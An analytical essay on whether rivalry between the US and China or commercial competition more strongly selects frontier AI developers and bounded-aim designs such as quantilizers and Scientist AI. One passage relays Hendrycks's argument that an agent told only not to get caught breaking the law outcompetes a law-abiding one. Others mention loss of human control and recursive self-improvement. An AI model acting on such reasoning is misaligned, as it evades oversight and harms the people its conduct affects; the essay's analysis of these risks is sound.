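# Rivalry between states as a selection pressure on AI developers

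## What selects AI developers, and what a bounded-aim design is

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and Chinese companies compete with all three. Customers and investors have a good deal of influence over how each company fares. Governments have some too, because they buy models, subsidize or restrict chips, and can threaten companies with legal action. The US and Chinese governments have both come to treat AI as a contest between their countries. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one country must win.

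A selection pressure is anything that makes developers or designs with a certain trait more likely to grow, survive or be imitated than those without it. Commercial selection works through customers, investors and competing firms, while state selection works through government contracts, subsidies, bans, legal threats and favors. Observers disagree about which is stronger, and some think state backing mainly shelters the companies that receive it. The disagreement matters for a proposal by some safety researchers to give AI systems deliberately limited aims. Such systems may do less for a buyer than systems without those limits, and whether a company can withstand that disadvantage depends on how hard its competitors press it and whether a government is also pressing it.

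### Levels and routes of selection

Selection can act on firms, the designs inside a firm, and states. A trait that helps at one level can hurt at another, so it is useful to distinguish the levels.

An AI firm that runs out of money leaves the field, and its methods go with it. Selection also happens inside firms, where researchers and managers choose which training methods get computing power and reach a product. They can reject a design before any customer sees it because they expect it to perform worse. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers agents that optimize "less strongly" for their target, but sets the idea aside because of an expected significant loss of performance. It is more favorable to training with a short planning horizon, which leaves performance over short periods intact.

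States are an odder population. A government whose AI industry falls behind may lose influence, and other governments may copy the policies of the one that got ahead. But states seldom disappear, and this contest has two main members, so elimination sorts very little here. Governments mostly imitate each other and prepare for what the other might do. (State selection, as defined above, is a different process: governments sorting firms.)

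The classic account of how selection works on companies comes from economics. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked what economists could still predict if managers had no foresight. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the travelers will be by evening, though none of them planned it. If somebody moves the gasoline to another road, the pattern of travel changes without any traveler changing course. Firms are selected by a similar process of elimination, in which those with losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. A large defense contract can change which firms survive, much as moving the gasoline changes the pattern of travel.

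Alchian added that traits can also spread by imitation, without any firm failing. Managers who cannot calculate the best course copy whatever the visibly successful firms have in common, and they may well copy the wrong thing. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair stops when its players are back to even. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, through luck alone. There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so a trait that the survivors share may have had nothing to do with their survival.

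The remaining route is adaptation before a threat. Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, observed that a firm such as General Motors, once large and very profitable, has reason to fear government action even if no regulator has authority over its prices. As that possibility grows, the firm shifts its behavior toward what the state finds acceptable. This adaptation leaves few traces because no agency cancels a contract and no company closes, so counting only punishments underestimates it.

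### Designs with a bounded aim

A maximizer pursues its goal as far as it can. The usual worry about maximizers is that no goal lists everything its designers care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A bounded-aim design is an AI system that pursues its goal only up to a set level, or within set limits of scope, time or effect. The short planning horizon that Google DeepMind favors is a limit on time. Other designers have used other kinds of limits.

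The oldest version comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s described people and firms as satisficers. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, considers options as they turn up, and takes the first that reaches that level, like a house seller who accepts the first offer above $400,000. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* applies the idea to AI and also drops the utility function (the numerical score that tells an agent how good an outcome is). *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) covers agents that must meet targets on several criteria on average. Plain satisficing doesn't limit the means an agent uses to reach its target, so a satisficer may crash the market if that is the first plan it finds that yields the target sum.

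The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the paper that MIRI was announcing, puts the bound on the search. The designer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful human, would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer.

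Since the quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the probability, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the human. If q = 0.1 and the human would choose a disastrous action once in a million times, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in a hundred thousand. The guarantee weakens over repeated choices because the multipliers compound. If a disaster takes six steps in a row and the human would take each step one time in ten, the human would complete all six about once in a million tries. With q = 0.1, the bound allows the quantilizer to take every step with certainty, so the bound gives no protection against this disaster. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten: a random pick is very likely safe, while the hardest possible search might have ended on the rotten one. It also raises the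 question of where trusted distributions would come from. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, works on an AI system that is bounded in scope. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system with no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans. It takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They call it non-agentic because it does not choose its outputs for the effects they will have.

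*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to keep a predictor disinterested. It requires training to depend only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so that what happens in the world after a prediction is released never becomes a reward. The dataset also marks most ordinary text as something somebody claimed, so the predictor treats a sentence expressing a goal as a fact about its author to be explained. The paper proves, from assumptions about training, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare to begin with, and training does not reward them.

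Scientist AI is more or less a maximizer of accuracy during training. It still seems reasonable to class it with the bounded designs, because its score can rise without anything outside the dataset changing.

AI companies also limit their products in ways that have little to do with aims, such as usage restrictions, which are contract terms forbidding some uses of a model, and refusals, in which the model itself declines a request. Scientist AI's predictor has a bounded aim but, by itself, has neither of these limits. It returns a probability for whatever anyone asks, and the guarantee in the 2026 paper does not cover deliberate human misuse. According to the 2025 paper, misuse could include designing bioweapons, tailoring election propaganda, or running software that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do next and then does it. Any refusals come from a separate guardrail, which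 the designers add to withhold an answer when the predicted extra risk of harm passes a threshold.

A coding agent would have only a usage restriction if its developer trained it to finish any task it gets and sold it under a contract that forbids work on weapons. Nothing in the model would stop a customer who broke the contract. Several of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen chat models have only refusal. Their training leads them to decline some requests, but their Apache 2.0 license forbids no field of use, and no part of their design limits how far they go with the requests they accept.

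These differences affect how to interpret the evidence on states. A government that makes a company remove a contract clause does not change the model's aims by doing so. A defense ministry could also be content to buy a bounded predictor for war planning.

### Slack in a market of few firms

Slack is the room a firm has to depart from the most profitable choice and still survive. An old argument holds that oligopolies, markets with only a few sellers, have slack to spare. Alchian made part of this argument. He insisted that firms need positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and that what matters is a firm's position relative to its actual competitors: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If there are few competitors and none has adopted the most profitable design, none needs to adopt it to survive.

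The economist John Hicks supplied another part in 1935, in a passage that Alchian and Kessel quote: "The best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." His reasoning was that the profit curve is almost flat near the point of highest profit. If a firm misses the best output by a small amount, its loss grows roughly with the square of the miss, so halving the miss cuts the loss to about a quarter. A manager who finds the last adjustments tiresome therefore gives up very little profit by skipping them. Similarly, a slight bound on an AI system's aims may cost its developer almost nothing, while a severe one would cost much more.

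Leibenstein (1966) collected evidence that firms pass up profitable improvements. Electric locomotives cut one of American copper mines' costs by 67 percent and were available from the mid-1920s, yet by 1940 they made up less than a third of the locomotives in use. British firms that hired consultants earned an average return of about 200 percent on the fees, so it is puzzling that more firms did not hire them. Leibenstein argued that the cause was motivation, because people and firms neither work nor search as hard as they could, and they try harder when something threatens them. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, recounts that the article drew intense criticism, led by George Stigler, who defended the orthodox view that firms minimize costs.

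Alchian and Kessel raised an objection that seems harder to answer. If managers fail to exploit a monopoly fully, someone who would can buy the company, so free capital markets should remove slack even where product markets do not. They explained easygoing monopolies by arguing that governments punish conspicuous profit, so managers take their reward as pleasant offices and colleagues instead. If so, managers can use slack for whatever they prefer, which allows a bounded-aim design but does not bring one about. A company run by people who worry about AI risk might use its slack for such a design, while one run by people who want to build the most powerful system first might use it for that.

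The concrete industry provides an unusually clean test of whether competition removes slack. Concrete starts to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with near neighbors, and the United States has a few hundred separate markets for nearly the same product. In *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?*, Backus (2020) used about 7,400 observations of plants from the censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992. Productivity was 3.98 percent higher where plants were one standard deviation closer together. Backus based this estimate on differences in demand, such as building permits and road spending, to separate the effect of competition from the tendency of strong plants to deter rivals.

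Backus then tested whether the gain came from weeding out weak plants. If it did, tougher markets should also shift more of their output to the productive ones, but they did not (the estimated effect was 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004). Two other methods, one of which modeled a plant's decision to close, supported the same conclusion. About a third of plants disappeared between one census and the next, so there was enough turnover for an effect of elimination to be detected. Instead, the plants in tougher markets seem to have run better. This supports the belief that weak competition leaves slack, and it suggests that firms lose their slack mostly by adapting and that elimination plays a smaller part than the evolutionary language implies.

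But concrete producers don't bring out a better product every few months, and Backus's model of closures assumes away research and development as a source of productivity. Backus's work therefore doesn't address the main doubt about slack, which is that a few firms can race to innovate as hard as many, or harder. Lumen Learning's *The Inefficiency of Monopoly*, an economics textbook chapter, contrasts Hicks's quiet life with the opposite incentive, in which firms strive for inventions in order to become monopolies. Leibenstein's own material includes a survey of industrial research at 77 companies, in which two-thirds said they had been forced into research for defensive purposes.

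Frontier AI in late 2026 is concentrated, at least in sales to businesses. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of large companies by the venture capital firm a16z, found that about 56 percent of their spending on models went to OpenAI. For 2026, the respondents forecast 53 percent for OpenAI and 18 percent each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* (Bowling, 2026) reports 2025 figures from another venture firm, Menlo Ventures, which put Anthropic first with 40 percent, followed by OpenAI with 27 and Google with 21. Although the two sets of figures have different leaders, the same three companies take nearly nine-tenths of the money in both. The sum of the squared market shares, which American antitrust agencies use to measure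 concentration, is at least 2,700 in either case. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The leading AI developers seem to face strong competition. On Menlo's figures, Anthropic's market share rose from 12 percent to 40 percent in two years, while OpenAI's fell from half to about a quarter. eWEEK's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* lists the pace of innovation among the factors that keep a small group ahead. The leaders also depend on very few buyers. The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* uses data from the payments company Ramp to report that 1 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers bring in 80 percent of their business revenue. A company that can lose half its share in two years probably has some room for inefficiency in how it runs its offices, but it has much less room for weaker models, and a bounded aim would be likely to make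 its models less capable.

### A weight for the state

To compare the market's pull with the state's, it helps to have a formula. The geneticist George Price devised one for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Its selection term is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

The trait, z, could be how far a company lets the military use its models, and z̄ is the trait's average across companies, weighted by company size. Fitness, w, is the factor by which a company grows over the period, and w̄ is average fitness. The covariance is positive when companies with more of the trait grow faster, and zero when the trait makes no difference to growth. Price's full equation has a second term for companies that change their own trait during the period. Most of what Backus found in the concrete industry would belong in that term.

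Now split fitness into a commercial part m and a state part s, and give the state a weight g between 0 and 1:

w = (1 − g)m + gs

This split is a device made for the present comparison. It is not a published model, and nobody has measured g. Because covariances add, the selection term splits in the same proportions, and state selection is the stronger of the two when

g · Cov(s, z) > (1 − g) · Cov(m, z)

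If the state and the market pull in opposite directions, the comparison is between the sizes of the two sides, without their signs.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an industry has four companies of equal size, two of which accept every military use (z = 1) and two of which do not (z = 0). Customers slightly prefer the second pair, so the commercial part of fitness is 1.2 for the first pair and 1.3 for the second. The government strongly prefers the first pair, so the state part is 2.0 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The covariances are −0.025 for the market and 0.375 for the state, which is fifteen times as large. The state's effect therefore outweighs the market's when g exceeds one-sixteenth, or about 6 percent. At g = 0.1, the share of the industry that accepts every military use rises from 50 to 51.2 percent in one period. A government that accounts for a small part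 of an industry's growth can therefore still have more influence than customers over which companies grow, if its preference between companies is much stronger than theirs.

The formula leaves out threats of closure. A company that the state shuts down loses its customers too, but a weighted sum would still include the company's commercial part. The formula also misses the effect of fearing closure. Suppose every developer drops a usage restriction because each expects to be banned otherwise. All of them now have the same trait, so the covariance and the measured strength of state selection are both zero, even though the government got everything it asked for.

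## The view that rivalry between states selects harder than markets

Governments can change how companies behave through fear alone, but they need a motive to apply and sustain that pressure. Some scholars and strategists think rivalry with other states gives governments a stronger motive than customers or investors ever have. Their argument began in international relations, decades before anyone applied it to AI.

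### Selection among states

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, was the main founder of neorealism, a theory that explains how states behave mostly by anarchy, the absence of any authority above them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz compared states to firms in a market. Neither states nor firms need to understand the system they belong to. Some adopt practices that work, and the others copy them or suffer for failing to. A state has no police to call, so it must defend itself, and it is at risk whenever it does so worse than its neighbors.

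Waltz expected states to copy one another a great deal. He pointed out that after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other continental powers soon imitated Prussia's professional military staff system. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on the book, such copying makes states act more alike than their cultures, regimes and histories would suggest. According to the same notes, states worry about what others could do to them before they ask whether the others are likely to try. A government that reasons this way would react to a rival's capable AI even if it saw no sign that the rival meant to use it in a war.

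Rivalry need not make states, or the things they build, into maximizers. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) treated power as a means and thought a state could have too much of it as well as too little. He contrasted this with the view of Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, that rational statesmen always strive for more power. A weak state invites attack, while a very strong one gives others a reason to arm and combine against it. A sensible government therefore wants an appropriate amount of power, which makes it a kind of satisficer. But the appropriate amount depends on what its rivals have. If two states each need to match the other, and neither is sure how far along the other is, what counts as enough can keep rising.

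Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory of technology. He named it military–economic adaptationism in 2015 and explained it at length in a February 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He was joining an old debate about who controls technological change. Writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had described technology as a force that drives society. A later generation, the constructivists, studied how particular machines were developed and found that people with competing ideas had chosen designs, such as the bicycle's, that were not fixed in advance.

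Dafoe's own account begins with a group that is free to use a new technology or ignore it. Any way of living needs resources to sustain itself and spread, so sooner or later the group meets economic competition. Over longer periods it also meets military competition, because even societies that had centuries of peace eventually faced a hostile neighbor. Once one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Constructivists liked to say that technology only opens a door, and Dafoe replied that military–economic competition "forces us through."

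Dafoe thinks the constructivists are also right, at a different scale. Someone who studies one laboratory for a year will mostly see people making decisions, since wars are rare and much of the effect of competition comes from people anticipating it. He calls this anticipation vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building a hundred planes to see which ones crash. Governments and companies likewise imagine how a contest would go and discard the options they expect would lose. Google DeepMind's decision to set aside agents that optimize less strongly would be a small example.

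The theory applies only if the technology gives its users a real advantage, somebody adopts it, and the adopters can reach those who have not. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which could weaken selection at that level, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics.

Dafoe treats military competition as a higher constraint than economic competition, but his theory wasn't designed to rank states against markets. A reader could accept the whole account and still think that economic competition accounts for most of the selection today. One of his own examples suggests as much. Britain's local power stations suited its preference for local government until they became too expensive, and Dafoe dates the change to a national grid to the Second World War. But Parliament authorized the grid in 1926,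 and it was operating in the 1930s, so cost seems to have mattered more than the war did.

### How the argument reached AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, applied the argument about societies to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that selection will act on AI agents because they vary, their traits carry over into later versions, and some will do better than others. Companies will give their agents different goals and constraints. One agent may be told never to break the law, and another only not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and more, so it will generally do better for its owner. Companies with less capable designs will then copy it.

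Hendrycks also described a hopeful scenario in which a fictional laboratory, OpenMind, is the first to discover how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a competing version. The good intentions of its researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI. People who put their hope in slack are hoping for roughly this outcome. Hendrycks thought it highly improbable because competition, "be it economic or national," would push people to hand over more decisions to AI and to loosen its constraints. He illustrated this with invented scenarios and didn't try to separate what corporations would do from what militaries would do.

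Two years later, Hendrycks treated states as the main actors in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. Like Waltz, they start from anarchy. They argue that states try to preserve their relative power because help from others is uncertain, even if none of them wants to dominate. AI could change the basis of that power, since a country with enough chips could run capable agents in place of a skilled workforce.

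They distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat the deterrent, perhaps by locating an enemy's submarines or stopping its missiles. They worry most about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it would speed up every later military innovation. They conclude that voluntary pauses by industry, or attempts to keep governments out, can't change the situation.

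The same paper contains a reason for restraint. A state that openly sought a monopoly would threaten the survival of its rivals, who could sabotage its data centers or training runs. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they think it already holds.

Opponents of an AI race describe the pressure in much the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing could lead to defeat, war or the loss of human control over AI. But they also expect states to sponsor the most powerful systems to extend their influence, and they expect states that don't prioritize power to lose influence to those that do. These writers have no interest in exaggerating the need to compete, but their agreement is less independent than it looks because they cite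 Hendrycks's 2023 paper, among others, for the point.

### What a state has to lose

The claim that states select harder than markets depends mainly on two differences between states and firms. One is that firms can usually fail without disaster. When an AI company goes bankrupt, its investors lose money, but its researchers find other jobs, another company buys its computers, and its founders can start again. A state that loses to a rival may lose its territory or its system of government, and its citizens have nowhere comparable to go. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red." They fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

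Firms also have a government above them. Suppose five companies would all like to sell a more limited product, but each expects to lose customers if it goes first. A regulator can impose the limit on all five, so that none falls behind the others. Nobody can do this for the United States and China. Dafoe's (2022) handbook chapter, *AI Governance*, describes force as everyone's final recourse under anarchy. Rendall and colleagues likewise think regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom but is hard to arrange between sovereign states. They add that critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. Rivalry between states can therefore weaken domestic regulators, which makes it harder for companies to escape their own competition.

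It is less clear how much a state stands to lose. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither can conquer the other without finding a way around its deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such attempts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, the loser of an AI contest would lose influence and income but survive, much as a firm survives the loss of market share.

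Officials might still act on the fear, but it isn't obvious that they have it. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they point out that the US government has let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead in AI would probably not allow those sales.

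### From rivalry to the design of AI systems

Dafoe links national power to particular designs through what he calls value erosion. When something people value reduces performance in a high-stakes contest, the competitors can come under pressure to sacrifice it. One of his examples is human control of weapons. The US Defense Department long gave priority to keeping a person "in the loop." But Dafoe quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who reported that even the department's supporters of human control conceded that they could not have it when a response must be instant.

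The same reasoning applies to bounded aims. If they make a country's best systems less capable, they weaken the country relative to a rival whose systems lack such limits, so the country's government has a reason to make developers remove the limits. Alchian's firms could loaf as long as their competitors loafed too, but the government compares its developers with those of another country. Even an oligopoly with no domestic pressure would then have very little slack.

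This inference holds only if the limits deprive the state of something that matters to it. Dafoe considers the objection that competition between states has coincided with two centuries of rising welfare and liberty. He answers that industry and then knowledge work made educated, free people more productive, so those values made countries more powerful, and competition preserved them. A limit on an AI system's aims might also survive competition if it made the system easier to predict and generals wanted predictable systems.

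The government must also be able to see the limit it wants to remove. Usage restrictions are written in a contract, where anyone can read them, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such restrictions. A limit inside the training method is much harder for an outsider to notice. Officials would more likely notice weak performance and demand better results. The developer would then decide how to get them, and might drop the limit or buy more chips.

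High stakes also do not determine how much of the industry a government can reach. In the formula that weighs the state's pull against the market's, they widen the difference between how the government treats compliant and defiant companies. They increase g, the weight of state support in a company's growth, only if the government decides to spend more or take more control.

### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

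Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and its warlords used them in large numbers in their civil wars. The Tokugawa regime put the samurai back at the top of society. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the regime also gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology.

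This lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steam-powered warships, demonstrated their cannon, and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. The Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again when he returned, and he said he would bring more. The regime fell within fifteen years. Its successors, the leaders of the Meiji Restoration, sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

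Dafoe values the case because most societies adjust to their neighbors so early that nobody can separate the outside pressure from their own preferences. Japan made its choice two centuries before the pressure came. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that only an island could have managed this, since a country on the steppes of Asia would have feared invasion all along. The sea gave Japan room to follow its own preferences, much as a lack of competitors does for a firm, until steamships arrived.

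Historians dispute much of this, including whether Japan gave up guns at all. The story became popular through *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), whose author, Noel Perrin, was a professor of English and not a specialist on Japan. Specialists have since objected that the regional lords kept guns in their armories and that gunnery schools continued to teach. The historian David Howell has written about the many farmers who owned guns, largely to protect their crops from animals. On this account, Japan stopped improving its guns but never lost them, and the simplest explanation is that it had no wars to fight. If so, Japan faced very little military selection during those two centuries. Dafoe's theory can accommodate that, but the case becomes a weaker example of a society choosing to resist competitive pressure.

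Perry's part in the regime's fall is also debatable. The shogunate already had weak finances and restless domains. Some Japanese leaders had started to adapt years before Perry came, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War. In 1850 the domain of Saga built a Western-style furnace to cast iron cannon. Dafoe also repeats a story that Perry gave the Japanese white flags to signal surrender, but some Japanese historians think the document behind it is a forgery.

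Saga's furnace is better evidence for Waltz than the ships are, because the domain copied a foreign practice without having lost a war. The threat behind Perry's demand still mattered, since Japan could not keep its ports closed against a much stronger navy, but Perry used his warships to get trade. The case therefore supports Dafoe's combination of military and economic pressure, and does little to show that one is stronger than the other. A theory that allows a society to delay for two hundred years is also of very little use in predicting what an AI company can get away with over the next five.

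### If states rarely die

Any theory of selection among states has to explain how it can work when so few of them die. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal collected data on this for *State Death* (2007). About half of the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, but since 1945 states have very rarely died by conquest, which Fazal attributes in part to a norm against it. She also found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were especially likely to die. Many states seem to have died because of their location, though their policies were no worse than their neighbors'.

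Waltz's followers can reply that his theory does not need many states to be eliminated, only that a government believe it could fall dangerously behind. The continental powers that adopted the Prussian staff system had all survived without it until then, and the concrete plants Backus studied adapted to competition in much the same way.

If this reply is right, rivalry still puts pressure on states, but we can be less confident about where that pressure leads. If states with bad practices died, the practices that spread would mostly be the ones that worked, whereas states that copy each other spread the practices their officials believe in. Other states imitated Prussia's general staff after Prussia had won two wars, but no war has shown that a country does better with AI systems that have no bounds. Officials could therefore easily copy the wrong trait, as Alchian thought managers do.

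They could even copy something their rival isn't doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of that story. They also warn that the story could push China into a race it had not entered. Talk of a race would then have created the pressure it was meant to describe, and developers in both countries would face that pressure as if China had been racing all along.

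### If many designs are good enough

A state under pressure might still survive whichever of many kinds of AI it had. Nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent. Dafoe observes that once a country can strike back after any attack, further warheads add little, and he says this is why China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. A country with bounded AI systems might similarly have enough, even if its rival had more.

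Dafoe doubts that AI will work this way. He suggests that it may have a "persistently steep strategic gradient," meaning that each improvement would keep adding to a country's power and no amount would be plainly sufficient. The compounding that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from superintelligence would make the gradient even steeper, because the leading country would also improve faster. A narrow gap in capability could then decide the contest, so even a limit that reduced capability slightly would be too great a disadvantage. China now has well over 300 warheads, which gives Dafoe's view some support by showing that the level that counts as enough can rise even for nuclear weapons.

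The evidence for a steep gradient in AI is mostly argument about systems that don't exist yet. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, changed military strength slowly, mostly by making whole economies more productive. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that comes close to a strategic monopoly. If they are right, a government has a reason not to push its developers as far as they can go, which is the danger Waltz saw in having too much power.

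Even under strong selection pressure, the leading country can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build up a healthy lead because it could then "cash in" part of it for safety. If American systems were nine months ahead and bounding their aims took three months, the United States could do so and still be ahead. With a two-month lead, the same delay would put it behind, and a country that is already behind has no lead to give up.

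Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed a government that would want to spend its lead on safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. They also consider AI much harder to count than planes or missiles, so a government with a nine-month lead might well believe that it has only two months.

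## The view that commercial markets remain the stronger selector

Governments may misjudge their lead over a rival country, but an American AI company knows who its closest competitors are, and they are also American. Its customers can switch to a competitor that releases a better model, and its investors can move their money there too. On this view, customers and investors decide which developers grow, and government contracts provide too little of the industry's money to change the result.

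Few writers argue outright that markets select AI developers more strongly than states do, but Karpf (2026) comes close in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf, a media scholar, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and thinks new technologies generally develop toward wherever the money is. In this account, states matter mainly because their rules make some uses of a technology profitable and others unprofitable.

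### Private money and the slack it leaves

Training a frontier model costs a great deal before the model earns anything, so investors decide which companies can try and customers decide which can continue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. Investors then paid about $94 billion for shares in its public offering, which Anthropic completed in November (Anthropic, 2026).

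Anthropic has limited slack despite its cash. Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, more than three times the cash and the share sale combined. The company can pay for this only if its sales keep growing or investors keep expecting them to.

Anthropic has mostly ruled out the takeovers that Alchian and Kessel expected to remove slack. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are supposed to have no financial stake elects most of the board. The company must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders who wanted the company to be more ruthless couldn't force that change by voting. The remaining pressure comes from customers and from the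 need to raise more money later.

Investors don't seem to object to every kind of restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. The stock had been trading for only eleven days, so this is weak evidence, and it concerns only investors. The delay will affect customers later, if a rival has the better model by then.

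Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, and his reason is probably the best argument for the commercial view. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, but only between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. On these figures, an American competitor would catch up long before a Chinese one could.

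If Chinese models caught up, developers elsewhere would face more pressure from them, but that pressure might still be commercial. A customer who switches to a Chinese model because it is cheaper is making a commercial choice, regardless of relations between the US and China.

### What Anthropic told investors about competition

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned that its duties as a public benefit corporation may conflict with its financial performance.

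Mowshowitz reports a much stronger claim, that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop" and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses that phrase for a possible future stage in which AI agents can build and train models, so that AI does the work of AI research. The claim about losing is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, from a list of takeaways, and Anthropic's wording may be more guarded.

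Companies also have a legal motive to list every threat they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one they left out. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. A warning in such a list is little evidence of how likely the threat is. Still, if Mowshowitz's summary is right, a company known for its caution believes it cannot survive in the market without automated AI research. The market would then be selecting for agents that can carry out long, open-ended projects, which is nearly the opposite of selecting for short planning horizons or narrow scope.

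Anthropic's conduct fits this view. Earlier in 2026 it loosened its safety policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping model training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Fortune (2026) reports that the new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts, so its caution depends on theirs. The company denied giving in to market pressure and described the change as a pragmatic response to a new political and competitive landscape, which could include both commercial competition and rivalry between states.

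By September, Amodei was asking for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argued that the industry should improve AI's capabilities more slowly. He proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One of them, as Mowshowitz outlines it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help.

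A company that says it must automate research to survive can still have reason to ask for a limit on doing so, because it would be much safer if its rivals couldn't automate research either. An American law would bind Anthropic's American competitors but not Chinese developers. Anthropic's request therefore makes most sense if it is thinking mainly of American competitors, or if it thinks the lead over China is long enough to give some of it up.

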